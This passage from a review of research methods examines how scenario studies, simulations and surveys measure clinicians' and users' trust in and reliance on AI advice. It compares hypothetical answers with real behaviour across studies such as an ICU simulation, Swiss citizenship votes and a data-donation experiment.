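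The 60% shows how many of the tool's errors get past the clinician, which matters most to patients, while the 7% shows how little of this is due to the tool changing the clinician's mind. The clinician's first answers were right in 70 cases and the final ones in 80, so the tool helped overall. A report should therefore include the whole table, or at least the formula.

A purely verbal scenario can't produce any of these figures. A clinician who says "I'd accept it most of the time" hasn't judged a set of right and wrong recommendations, so there is nothing to calculate a rate from. Asking for a percentage doesn't help, because people can't count the errors they would fail to notice.

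Scenario studies can solve this problem by including cases with known answers. Salovaara and Vahvelainen could tell how often their imaginary freelancers accepted wrong advice because they had planted the errors themselves. The referral team could use old letters for which three cardiologists had agreed on a priority, and record each clinician's first answer, whether they opened the letter, and their final answer. These records would also measure scrutiny. If a clinician accepts twelve wrong rankings and opens the letter in four of those cases, they missed the error four times despite opening the letter and didn't look the other eight times. A clearer button for opening the letter might help when clinicians don't look, but not when they look and miss the error.

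A study with few wrong cases gives only a rough estimate of how often a clinician accepts errors. If a clinician accepts six out of ten wrong rankings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Including more errors makes the estimate more precise, but it also makes the tool look worse than it is, so clinicians may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Results also depend on who takes part. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly online workers.

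### When trust and reliance separate

A trust questionnaire is not enough to measure reliance, because people don't rely on systems exactly as much as they trust them. *Show me the evidence* reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and how often people followed the AI, which implies that differences in trust account for only about 18% of the variation in following it (0.425² ≈ 0.18). Even this figure is hard to interpret, because the paper also reports negative correlations within the groups that saw different explanations.

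In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback on their answers rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet they followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. From the ratings alone, a team would have predicted that most people would ignore the assistant.

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, offer a possible reason for such gaps. They interviewed eight graduate students who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by humans and by AI. The students trusted AI less than teaching assistants but used it more, because it was private and always available. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The students also avoided asking teaching assistants for fear of looking incompetent.

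Eight students from one field are a small sample, and Pal and colleagues did not observe how often the students used either source. The study still shows that interviews can uncover reasons for relying on a tool that are unrelated to trust. At the referral clinic, for instance, clinicians might accept rankings they doubt if they would have to write a justification for overruling one. The interviewer could ask, "Would you ever go along with the tool when you thought it was wrong?"

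Trust ratings are just as poor a guide to scrutiny. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people spend about 15 minutes with CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers find and summarise the studies on a question. It pauses at several points for the user's approval. When asked how far they trusted its summaries "without additional human checking", 35% of participants chose 4 or 5 out of 5.

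Islam and colleagues explicitly refuse to report that a third of users would skip the checks. The rating measures an attitude, and some participants may have thought that "additional" meant checks beyond those the system already requires. To find out who skips checks, a researcher would have to record whether people open the cited papers before they click "approve".

Records have gaps too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers in real conversations, notes that transcripts show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. Someone who looks up a claim in a textbook without mentioning it appears not to have checked it. The referral team's software would also not record a clinician's phone call to the GP, so the team should combine its logs with the kinds of check clinicians mentioned in interviews.

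### What reliance measures miss

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers pay too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (TRAP). They believe these measures can miss both the benefits and the failures of clinical AI.

One problem is that clinicians often follow only part of a recommendation. If the referral tool suggests "urgent" and Dr Osei changes "routine" to "soon", the clinician has neither accepted nor rejected the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves towards a recommendation:

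Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a clinician first suggests a wait of ten weeks, the tool suggests four and the clinician settles on seven, the weight of advice is (7 − 10) / (4 − 10) = 0.5. This formula cannot be used when the tool suggests a treatment plan and the clinician adopts two of its five parts.

Sivaraman and colleagues also object that experiments often give the AI an unrealistic role. In a study, clinicians see its advice just before they decide, but on a ward it may appear after they have placed an order. Experiments also tend to isolate the AI's task from the rest of the clinician's work. A wrong diagnosis counts as harmful if the clinician accepts it, even though it might have led to a test that helped the patient. And clinicians may find unplanned uses, such as showing an AI's explanation to a patient or using it to justify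 a decision to a colleague.

These are good objections to treating a low over-reliance rate as proof that a tool is beneficial, but weaker objections to measuring over-reliance at all, and Sivaraman and colleagues don't want to abandon such measures. When a clinician accepts a wrong "routine" ranking, an urgent patient may wait four months instead of two weeks. A hospital can use old letters to detect whether clinicians accept wrong rankings before the tool goes live, but it might need years of patient records to detect a change in health. Reliance rates also help explain a disappointing result by showing whether clinicians ignored the tool or followed its mistakes, which are problems that need different remedies.

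Sivaraman and colleagues recommend more realistic experiments, such as letting radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient. Scenario interviews can help a team decide what to record in such experiments. If the interviewer asks, "What else might you use the ranking for?", a clinician may say that they would read the highest-ranked letters first thing in the morning, before they get tired. That could benefit patients even if the tool never led the clinician to change a letter's priority, and the team would know to record the order in which clinicians read the letters.

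## What have scenario studies of AI done and found?

Dekker and Woods asked working air traffic controllers about a drawing of a future radar screen. They could not compare the controllers' answers with free flight, because it did not exist. AI researchers have since asked similar questions using written stories, storyboards, timed cases and a mock hospital room. The more realistic studies record more of what people do, but none of the researchers below checked how their participants later used a finished tool.

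### Written and drawn scenarios

In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan and colleagues used a scenario to explore social transparency, which means showing an AI's users how others have treated its advice. For example, Dr Osei might learn more from "two colleagues overruled a ranking like this last month" than from a technical explanation of the ranking.

For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) ran nine online workshops with 43 people who write software at a large technology company. Each workshop covered one use of AI: translating code between programming languages, completing half-written code, or turning plain English into code. Participants were introduced to Alex, a fictional engineer whose team is getting the tool, and saw code that real models had produced. The facilitator asked them to imagine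 being Alex and write down what Alex would want to know. Participants then grouped the questions and voted for the most important ones.

Sun and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 categories. The largest, with about 16% of the questions, concerned what to give the AI, such as whether Alex could describe a whole problem in one sentence or would have to break it up. Participants also often asked what the tool could produce, how it worked, how well it performed and how to get better results from it. One asked how learning to phrase requests differed from "just learning an actual language".

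The researchers also showed participants code with wavy underlines marking the lines the model was unsure about. Participants found the underlines useful but wanted to see alternative versions, learn why the model was unsure and run the doubtful line by itself. When the facilitator asked about social transparency, participants wanted to know which colleagues used the AI well, what problems those colleagues had run into, and whether a person or the AI had written a piece of code.

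One of the translations contained a subtle bug, which the facilitator pointed out so that participants could react to it. Pointing it out was a good way to start a discussion about errors, but it means the workshops can't show whether programmers would have found the bug themselves. Sun and colleagues also noticed that less experienced participants asked fewer questions, perhaps because they found it harder to recognise or express what they needed to know. A team that only counts questions could therefore underestimate beginners' needs.

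These results date from a time when the translation model got only 30% to 70% of translations right, depending on the languages, and most software engineers had never used such tools. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A programmer can hand over a whole job in a paragraph, so the question about breaking up problems matters much less. Questions about who wrote the code and where the training data came from remain more relevant because they concern responsibility and licences more than the model's ability. None of the 11 categories is about what the tool may do without permission, such as deleting files, which is unsurprising because the workshops were about tools that only suggest code.

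Sun and colleagues chose the situations themselves, but Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) let their participants choose them in *My Future with My Chatbot*. They asked 106 people in the United States to write a short story about a good or bad effect of personal chatbots. Each story needed a time and place, characters with goals, and a plot that led to the effect. Participants then explained why the effect mattered and how it related to their values. The stories covered a wide range of effects on individuals and society, including unusual ones that might matter only to small groups. The effects participants expected varied with their backgrounds and attitudes to AI.

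This approach can uncover situations that researchers would not have thought of, but the instructions may have influenced the stories. The instructions listed weaknesses of chatbots, including inaccuracy, bias and poor privacy, so a story about privacy may partly echo them. They also asked for creative, believable and plausible stories and offered a $2 bonus for the best tenth of them. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that the most convincing stories aren't necessarily the most likely. Kieslich and colleagues wanted to map possible effects, so this is a problem only for someone who treats the number of stories about an effect as a measure of its probability. Chatbots are now common enough for researchers to check which effects have occurred.

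Jung, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence*, used storyboards, which tell a story in a short series of captioned pictures. They interviewed 18 people, ten of them disabled, who worked online in teams of disabled and non-disabled colleagues. The study was about "allyship", the informal help that colleagues give each other. Each participant discussed four imaginary AI tools:

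- One helps people write a profile of the support they find useful.
- One passes on a request for help so that the person doesn't have to ask in front of the group.
- One notices when a colleague may need support and suggests that teammates offer it.
- One suggests more tactful wording when someone offers help.

For each storyboard, the interviewer first asked, "What is your gut reaction to this design?" The interviewer later asked how it would feel to give or receive the help, and whether participants had been in a similar situation.

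The questions about past experience produced some of the best material. One participant had guessed from a colleague's behaviour that he was neurodivergent, and started sending him deadline reminders. She later learned that he had a mobility disability and used a wheelchair. This is good evidence that people misjudge what colleagues need, and it doesn't depend on anyone predicting how they would use an AI. When Jung and colleagues first coded the interviews, they prioritised concrete examples like this over general statements about what people should do.

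Participants liked explaining their needs only once, but a woman with attention deficit disorder feared that a request for support could come up in her performance review. Another participant was happy for the AI to ask someone to turn on captions, but wanted to talk to a colleague directly before giving up time in her calendar. Several worried that help would seem less sincere if an AI had prompted it.

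In all four storyboards, the AI's suggestions work. For instance, a teammate agrees to help when the AI prompts them, and the colleague who needs support accepts the offer. Participants had to think of the problems themselves, so their objections are more convincing than their praise. The storyboards also showed only private, text-based tools that mostly waited for permission, because six people in an earlier round had preferred these. The study therefore provides little evidence about how teams would react to a more assertive AI. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show how people would use such tools in practice, and recommend studying prototypes or deployed systems in real teams.

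### Speed dating

Jung and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes on each storyboard. Speed dating, which Davidoff and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a faster method. Researchers show participants many short encounters with possible technologies and ask a pointed question after each one to find out which needs are real and what people would not accept.

Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, used speed dating to study AI helpers for older adults. In one storyboard, Pat and her son are arguing about whether she is still safe to drive when a bot mentions another two dangerous incidents from last week. In another, a bot locks the front door when Felix, who has memory problems and has wandered off before, tries to leave the house alone. After each story, the researcher asked a question such as "Should an agent decide when it is no longer safe for someone to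 drive?"

The 34 participants were 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs of a person with memory problems and the relative who cared for them. In sessions of about an hour, the healthy participants discussed an average of 5.9 storyboards, and the pairs discussed 3.5.

Many healthy participants did not want a helper yet, and some feared that accepting one would make them more likely to develop dementia. But they also imagined that if they ever needed a helper, it would already know them well. Chang and colleagues call this a paradox, because a helper can only learn someone's habits over the years if the person adopts it early. Participants with memory problems were more willing to use a helper right away. Some wanted it to speak up for them once they could no longer speak up for themselves, and one suggested including it in their legal paperwork.

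The interviews give reason for caution about asking people to predict their own behaviour. After seeing a story about unpaid bills, a 71-year-old in the healthy group who had reported memory problems said, "You could forget sometimes, but I don't forget". Another participant described a 92-year-old mother-in-law who had knocked off about four side mirrors but kept driving until a mechanic refused to inspect her car. This participant expected to make a better decision when the time came, and may do so, but the mother-in-law might have predicted the same about herself at 73.

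Chang and colleagues conclude that people want a more active helper as their health declines. This is plausible, but they compared different people instead of following the same ones over time. The interviews also differed, because participants with memory problems answered next to the relative who cared for them. Some may have welcomed a helper more readily because they did not want to seem like a burden.

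In pilot sessions, people with memory problems reacted badly to technology described as "AI" or an "agent" but were more open to the same stories when it was called a "bot". The researchers therefore used "bot" in the final storyboards. This kept the discussion on the underlying needs, but it makes the study a poor guide to how people would respond to a product sold as an AI agent.

### Role-play and simulated tools

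*Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024) used role-play, which requires participants to act. In it, 24 American journalists played through breaking-news situations, deciding whether a video was genuine and what to publish. They had a tool for detecting deepfakes, which are fake videos made with AI. The journalists checked information diligently but sometimes relied too heavily on the tool. They might not have predicted this overreliance, since checking facts is part of their job.

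Researchers can go further by simulating the tool and planting errors in its advice. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, did this for emergency treatment of injured children. They recruited 35 physicians and other clinicians from six American hospital systems and gave each 12 online cases based on real patients. A voice described each case for about 90 seconds while a clock counted down. Participants had until 30 seconds after the description ended to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

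Participants had no AI support in three cases. In another three, a display summarised the patient's information as it arrived. In the remaining six, the same display also gave recommendations about transfusion and surgery after the description ended. Nine of these 12 recommendations were right. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

The researchers analysed 816 decisions, after excluding one participant who had technical problems. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone did not significantly improve accuracy, but participants ranked it as more effective than no AI, so a team that had asked only for opinions would have concluded that the summary worked.

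The timing of the decisions was more surprising. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the system had a recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. These were the results when they did see it:

| Final decision | Right recommendation (203 decisions) | Wrong recommendation (71 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 132 | 36 |
| Wrong | 69 | 34 |
| No answer in time | 2 | 1 |

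By the simplest formulas, over-reliance was 34/71, or 48%, and under-reliance was 69/203, or 34%. But in 26 of the 34 cases of apparent over-reliance, the participant had already chosen the wrong answer. Only two people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. When participants had a wrong answer and then saw a right recommendation, they corrected their answer in only 15 of 66 cases.

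These small numbers make it doubtful that the recommendations caused the whole improvement. Participants who settled on an answer before the description ended, while the two displays were still identical, were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% in cases with just a summary. Part of this gap arises because people who later corrected an answer are not counted as early deciders, but there were too few of them to explain all of it. Chance may explain some of the rest, and the overall difference in accuracy between the two displays was not statistically significant.

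Mastrianni and colleagues had also surveyed 19 physicians before building the displays. Of these, 17 wanted recommendations, and only three wanted to know how the model had been developed. In the experiment, however, 12 of the 35 participants ignored the recommendations, and some said they didn't trust them because they had no information about the system's training. This suggests that people may overlook their need for that information until a system disagrees with them. The comparison is imperfect because most of the surveyed physicians worked in emergency medicine at one hospital, while most participants in the experiment were surgical staff.

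Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, recreated the patient, the room and the rest of the team, which online experiments leave out. In a simulated hospital room, 38 intensive care physicians examined a mannequin, read a paper chart and a monitor, and talked to a nurse played by one of the researchers. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommendation, and then chose again.

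The researchers had written the AI's advice themselves. It was safe for four patients and unsafe for two, for whom it recommended far too much or too little treatment. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, the researchers chose types of case familiar in British intensive care, such as pneumonia and COVID. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels.

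Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues reasonably assume that the colleague would usually have rejected the advice, but no colleague was actually consulted. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior ones 28%, so the 92% could be too high for a night shift when nobody senior is free.

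Eye-tracking glasses showed that physicians made 37% more fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the AI screen when its advice was unsafe. But they did not look more at the AI's explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. A physician who says in an interview that they would go back to the chart if the advice looked odd may therefore be wrong. However, the physicians had studied the chart only minutes earlier and may have remembered it. The glasses also provided usable data for only 19 of the 38 physicians.

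As part of the test, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind after one of the two unsafe recommendations. This worked in about 2 of 38 attempts (5%). A real nurse who has worked with the physician for years might have more influence than a stranger following a script.

Even in this realistic room, the main result depends on a hypothetical question. Physicians said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to give it to the patient automatically. Festor and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, but this result is still a reason not to treat the 83% as a measure of what physicians did with the doses.

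The 83% may also be too high for a real ward. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses, which they point out are easier to spot than small errors. One in three recommendations was unsafe, so physicians may have been unusually alert. They also had no time limit and only one patient to think about.

### Real users, imagined stakes

The participants in these simulations knew their jobs but not the tool. *Humans, AI, and Context* instead studied 20 active users of the bird-identification app Merlin, 19 of whom used it at least once a week. These users could describe particular occasions when the app had been right or wrong and how they had checked its answers.

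Besides the game show, the interviewers described a scenario in which the participant takes a sick bird to a vet who does not know its species. The participant has to decide whether to recommend Merlin so that the vet can choose a treatment. Participants generally trusted the app, but they decided against using it in some of the high-stakes situations. In everyday use, they often checked its identifications before accepting them.

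Someone who has never used Merlin could give the same answers, but the regular users had better evidence for them because they had learned through use when the app tends to fail. First-time participants lack this dynamic learned trust. The regular users were still guessing about the vet, because knowing an app doesn't tell you how you will behave when an animal's life depends on it. The study also excluded people who had tried Merlin, found it unreliable and deleted it, and they might have been more sceptical.

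This suggests that a hospital could find better participants among clinicians who already use a similar ranking tool elsewhere. They could discuss the new clinic's scenario alongside first-time participants and describe how their checking changed after the first few weeks, although their experience applies only as far as the two tools and clinics are alike.

### Choosing a medium

It is tempting to rank these studies from least to most realistic, but realism has several parts, and a study can include some without the others:

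| Study | AI output | Participants make the decision | Time limit on decisions | Other people involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Real | No | No | Fellow participants |
| Jung and colleagues | Drawn | No | No | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Drawn | No | No | A relative, in nine of 25 sessions |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Simulated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Festor and colleagues | Simulated | Yes | No | A scripted nurse |
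| *Humans, AI, and Context* | Real, from past use | Only in past use | No | No |

The simulated hospital room looks more like a ward than the online cases do, but it had no time limit. The cheaper online study is therefore more relevant for forecasting what clinicians do when rushed, while the room is better for forecasting whether they ask a colleague for help. No patient could come to harm in either study, so neither can show how fear of a real mistake affects people.

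Real AI output is especially useful for first-time participants. Sun and colleagues report that people repeatedly asked whether the examples reflected what the AI could do. With real output, the facilitator could answer yes, and participants did not have to invent the tool's abilities. However, real output goes out of date quickly. Simulated output lets researchers control the number of errors and represent a better model than today's, but the results then depend on the researchers' guess about which errors the future tool will make.

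Each medium also uses participants' time differently. Jung and colleagues got 72 discussions of storyboards from 18 people. Chang and colleagues got about 126 from 25 sessions, with less time to ask about each one. Mastrianni and colleagues collected 816 decisions from 34 clinicians, while Festor and colleagues collected 228 trials from 38 physicians but learned much more about each one. Recruitment is harder for a simulated room because clinicians have to be at the hospital, and the room also requires equipment and someone to play the nurse.

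To keep costs down, Mastrianni and colleagues started with the cheapest method, a survey, which they used to decide what the display should contain. They then showed mock-ups to nine physicians in half-hour interviews before building the timed experiment. The physicians wanted the display to highlight abnormal values and changes over time, so the final version did both.

The referral team could follow a similar order. It might use storyboards to ask clinicians, patients and GPs what they would object to, then give the clinicians a working screen with 40 old letters and 30 minutes to review them. Five clinicians said they would open the letter even when time was short, and the timed test would show how many of them do so with 45 seconds per letter. It would take half an hour of each clinician's time and some work to prepare the letters. It would not show what clinicians do in routine work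 six months later, outside a study.

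## How well do hypothetical answers predict what people do?

None of the scenario studies described so far compared people's answers with their later use of a finished tool. But researchers have compared imagined and real choices on other subjects, including citizenship votes, job applications and requests for personal data. They call the difference between imagined and real choices "hypothetical bias".

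### Three kinds of accuracy

Hypothetical answers can accurately predict how often people will do something, how much a change in the situation will raise or lower that rate, or which individuals will do it. They can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

Suppose the referral team asks clinicians how often they would open the original letter when the tool disagrees with them. After launch, the hospital tries the tool with and without reasons and checks the software logs. All the numbers are invented:

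| Version of the tool | Clinicians say they would open | Clinicians open | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 90% | 45% | 45 points |
| Reasons | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| Effect of giving reasons | −20 points | −20 points | None |

The interviews predicted the effect of giving reasons exactly, but they were wrong by 45 percentage points about how often clinicians leave disputed letters unopened. With reasons on the screen, clinicians leave 75 of every 100 unopened, compared with the 30 predicted. The interviews therefore gave the hospital the correct answer if it only wants to know whether giving reasons makes clinicians check less, but badly misled it if it was counting on clinicians to catch the tool's errors.

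Even the effect that was forecast correctly was right only in percentage points. The interviews implied that reasons would cut the number of opened letters by about a fifth (from 90 to 70), but in the logs reasons cut it by almost half (from 45 to 25). A team should therefore decide before launch whether it is forecasting the change in percentage points or the relative change.

Interviews can predict the overall rate correctly without predicting what each person will do. Suppose 60 of 100 clinicians say they would usually open the letter, and 60 later do, so the predicted rate is correct. But if the clinicians who opened it were 36 of the 60 who said yes and 24 of the 40 who said no, then 60% of each group opened it, and a clinician's answer did not help predict what that clinician would do. The hospital could not use the interviews to choose whom to train.

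### Swiss citizenship votes

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some municipalities there held referendums on whether to give citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared these votes with their 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. Each respondent judged invented applicants who varied at random in seven features that had also appeared on the leaflets, such as country of origin, education and language skills.

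In the real votes, applicants' country of origin had the largest effect. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. Hainmueller and colleagues estimated 21 such effects from the votes and checked how closely five survey designs reproduced them. They later tested one of the designs on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

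| Survey design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants, in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant, in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant, in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two applicants in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| The same, university sample | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

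An average error of 2 points is impressive, but many of the real effects were close to zero, which a survey can match easily. The best design also reproduced the large penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. That result is more convincing because people might have hidden this prejudice from a researcher.

The hypothetical answers were much less accurate at predicting the overall rejection rate. The best design implied that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants, but they actually rejected 37%. Because the ballots were secret, nobody could test whether individuals voted the way they had answered.

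The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, but responses to it showed almost none of the origin penalty. Hainmueller and colleagues think that people who saw two applicants paid more attention, while many of those who saw one accepted everybody. For the referral team, this suggests that copying the look of the future screen matters less than getting clinicians to think about each case. The team could show clinicians two disputed letters together and ask which they would open first.

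Hainmueller and colleagues argue that their test was hard because the topic was sensitive and more than ten years had passed since the votes. In other ways it was much easier than forecasting how people will use an unfamiliar technology. The analysis included only people who said they had voted in such referendums, so they had made this kind of decision before. Voters got most of what they knew about an applicant from the leaflet, which the survey could copy. Voting yes took no more effort than voting no. A clinician who has never used the referral tool has to imagine it, will learn from its mistakes once they use it, and saves time by not checking its output.

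### German job applications

Hypothetical answers can get effects right and levels wrong, but a German study found almost the reverse. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to take a survey about nearly identical applicants, each with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate. The 480 employers who completed it each judged eight applicants and decided which ones they would invite to the next stage.

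Employers invited 54% of the applicants in reality and 59% in the survey. These rates are close, but the gap would have been wider if the survey had not also included some applicants with weaker school qualifications. The effects of having a Turkish name and of dropping out of college did not match. A Turkish name reduced the chance of a real invitation by 7 percentage points but made no difference in the survey. Having dropped out of college made no significant difference in reality but reduced the chance of an invitation in the survey by 5 points.

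Social pressure could explain the result for Turkish names, since few employers want to admit to discrimination, but it can't easily explain the result for college dropouts, because employers can openly prefer one education to another. Forster and Neugebauer also found that the survey answers were no closer to the real results among employers who were less inclined to give socially desirable answers, or among those who took longer over the survey. The match also didn't improve when they compared only employers who had taken part in both halves of the study.

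The employers were experienced, the materials were realistic, and the decision was one they make regularly. If they could still be wrong about what influences them, a referral team should be cautious when a clinician says a one-sentence reason would make no difference.

### Donating personal data

*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) measured how well a person's answer predicts that person's behaviour, which neither of these studies did. In May 2022, 1,000 members of a Hungarian survey panel read 12 descriptions of research projects that would ask for their social media data. The descriptions varied in features such as the payment offered and the kinds of data requested. For each one, people rated how likely they would be to take part, from 0 to 10. About nine months later, the researchers invited them to take part in a real project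 of this kind. The analysis covers the 769 people who were still on the panel and had the necessary accounts.

Of these 769 people, 62% agreed to take part, but only 21% donated their data. Average willingness had been 5.1 out of 10 for the scenarios closest to the real project. The association between willingness and donation was 0.28, so differences in stated willingness accounted for about 8% of the variation in who donated.

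The answers still had some predictive value. Among people who had given a 10, 34.7% donated, compared with 7.7% of those who had given a 0. The ratings would therefore help considerably in choosing the most likely donors to invite, even though about two-thirds of the people who gave a 10 did not donate.

The characteristics that predicted willingness to donate also differed from those that predicted donation. Willing people tended to worry less about privacy and score higher on openness to new experiences. Openness had no detectable effect on who donated, and most of the privacy attitudes mattered less. Education mattered more. The predicted chance of donating was under 10% for people with the least education and over 30% for those with a university degree. Younger people were also somewhat more likely to donate.

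A likely reason is that the real task was difficult. Participants had to request files from Facebook and Google, download them, upload them to another site and then fill in a long questionnaire. About a quarter of the sample gave up during the upload. People imagining a donation seem to have considered whether they approved of it, but actually donating also required them to get through these steps. Similarly, clinicians at the referral clinic who believe in checking might say in interviews that they would do it, but the logs might show few checks by those who lack the time.

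The nine-month gap and the more detailed real request may have weakened the association. Kmetty and Stefkovics point to an earlier study by Keusch and colleagues, who asked people for their Facebook data at the end of the same survey that measured their willingness to share it. About 80% were willing and about a third completed the donation, but similar characteristics predicted willingness and donation. Kmetty and Stefkovics did not test whether features such as payment affected donations in the same way as stated willingness, so their results don't contradict the Swiss ones.

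### Which result is more typical?

Economists have studied the problem for longer, because they often ask people what they would pay for something that is not yet for sale. In a choice experiment, a shopper might choose between two imaginary kinds of apple that differ in price and labelling, or choose neither. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) reviewed such work in two papers, both called *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*. Slightly more than half of the studies that tested for hypothetical bias found clear signs of it. The rest found no significant bias or had mixed results.

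Many studies found that hypothetical answers were biased on the total amount people would pay and on how many would buy anything, but not on how people traded one feature against another. This is closer to the Swiss pattern than to the German one. It suggests that clinicians' answers are safer for comparing two versions of a screen than for predicting how often anyone will look at it.

The size of the bias also depended on the field. Experiments on health often found very little, while those on consumer goods and transport commonly found significant bias. The health results don't show that clinicians' forecasts are reliable, because choosing between vaccines in a survey has little in common with deciding whether to open each of forty letters in an afternoon.

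### Why imagined and real choices differ

For *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours*, Hayes, Hudek and colleagues (2020) searched for anything that might make hypothetical decisions more or less consistent with real ones. They found 27 factors in 68 articles and sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person deciding | 7 | More educated people may be more consistent |
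| How the person thinks | 10 | People wrongly predict their own emotions |
| The hypothetical task | 8 | Real consequences improve consistency |
| The match with the real task | 2 | Similar participants and procedures improve consistency |

Several of these factors would probably make clinicians overestimate how much they will check. One is social desirability, the wish to look good to the researcher, which affects hypothetical decisions more than real ones. A doctor who says "I'd open the letter" can appear conscientious without having to read it.

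People also deliberate more when nothing is at stake. In an interview, a clinician can weigh the arguments for and against the tool's ranking, whereas at work the same clinician is trying to finish the list. People also think about imagined choices more abstractly. It seems obvious that a doctor should check a doubtful ranking, but in practice the decision may be whether to open a four-page letter about a tired 58-year-old when the next clinic starts in ten minutes.

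People are poor at predicting how they will feel. When calm, they underestimate how much hunger, fear or anger will influence them. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap. A clinician may not foresee how boring it will be to check a tool's hundredth sensible ranking, or how unpleasant it will be to overrule the tool a day after wrongly overruling it. This matters especially for participants who are new to such tools, because they have no memory of these feelings.

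A team can counteract some of these factors when it writes the scenario. A time limit leaves less room for deliberation, and a specific patient makes the choice less abstract, but boredom is harder to reproduce in an hour. Hayes and colleagues found evidence that people are less consistent when a scenario leaves more to the imagination, which is another reason to state the tool's error rate.

The list is mainly a set of hypotheses. Of the 68 articles, 44 came from behavioural economics and only four concerned health behaviour. Some factors rest on several reviews, others on a single experiment, and one has no data behind it. In some of the experiments, the "real" decision was just a choice with a small payment attached. The factors can also conflict. People supposedly deliberate more over hypothetical choices, but one study found that they pay more attention to the details of real ones. A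 team therefore can't add up the factors to calculate how far to lower its forecast.

### Aversion to AI

People might also react differently to AI in a scenario than in real use. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) examined this in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) of how consumers respond to AI. It covers 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 participants.

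To compare studies that used different scales, they expressed each effect as Cohen's d:

d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual responses vary. The average d was −0.21, which indicates a small aversion to AI. If trust ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, this is a difference of about 0.3 points. If the ratings are also normally distributed, a random rating of the AI would still be higher than a random rating of the human about 44% of the time.

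Effects vary widely around the average. According to the *Descriptive Statistics* that the team published with its code, the true effect in a comparable new study would probably fall between −1.20 (strong aversion to AI) and 0.78 (strong preference for it). Aversion has also declined, from −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 since 2020. The newest experiments date from 2023, so these figures can't show how people respond to the AI of late 2026.

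Zehnle and colleagues report less aversion to AI in studies that more closely resemble real use. If so, scenario participants will tend to sound more hostile to an AI tool than they turn out to be. A forecast based on their answers could dangerously overestimate how carefully people will check the tool's output. A clinician who says "I'd never just accept what it tells me" may accept far more of that output, including mistakes, once the tool is an ordinary part of the screen.

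The evidence for this pattern is thinner than it sounds. Only 21 of the 440 effects came from field settings, and the separate comparisons are inconclusive:

| Feature of the study | d with the feature | d without it |
|---|---|---|
| Field setting | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| More than text to look at | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Incentives tied to the choice | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Measures behaviour | −0.14 | −0.23 |

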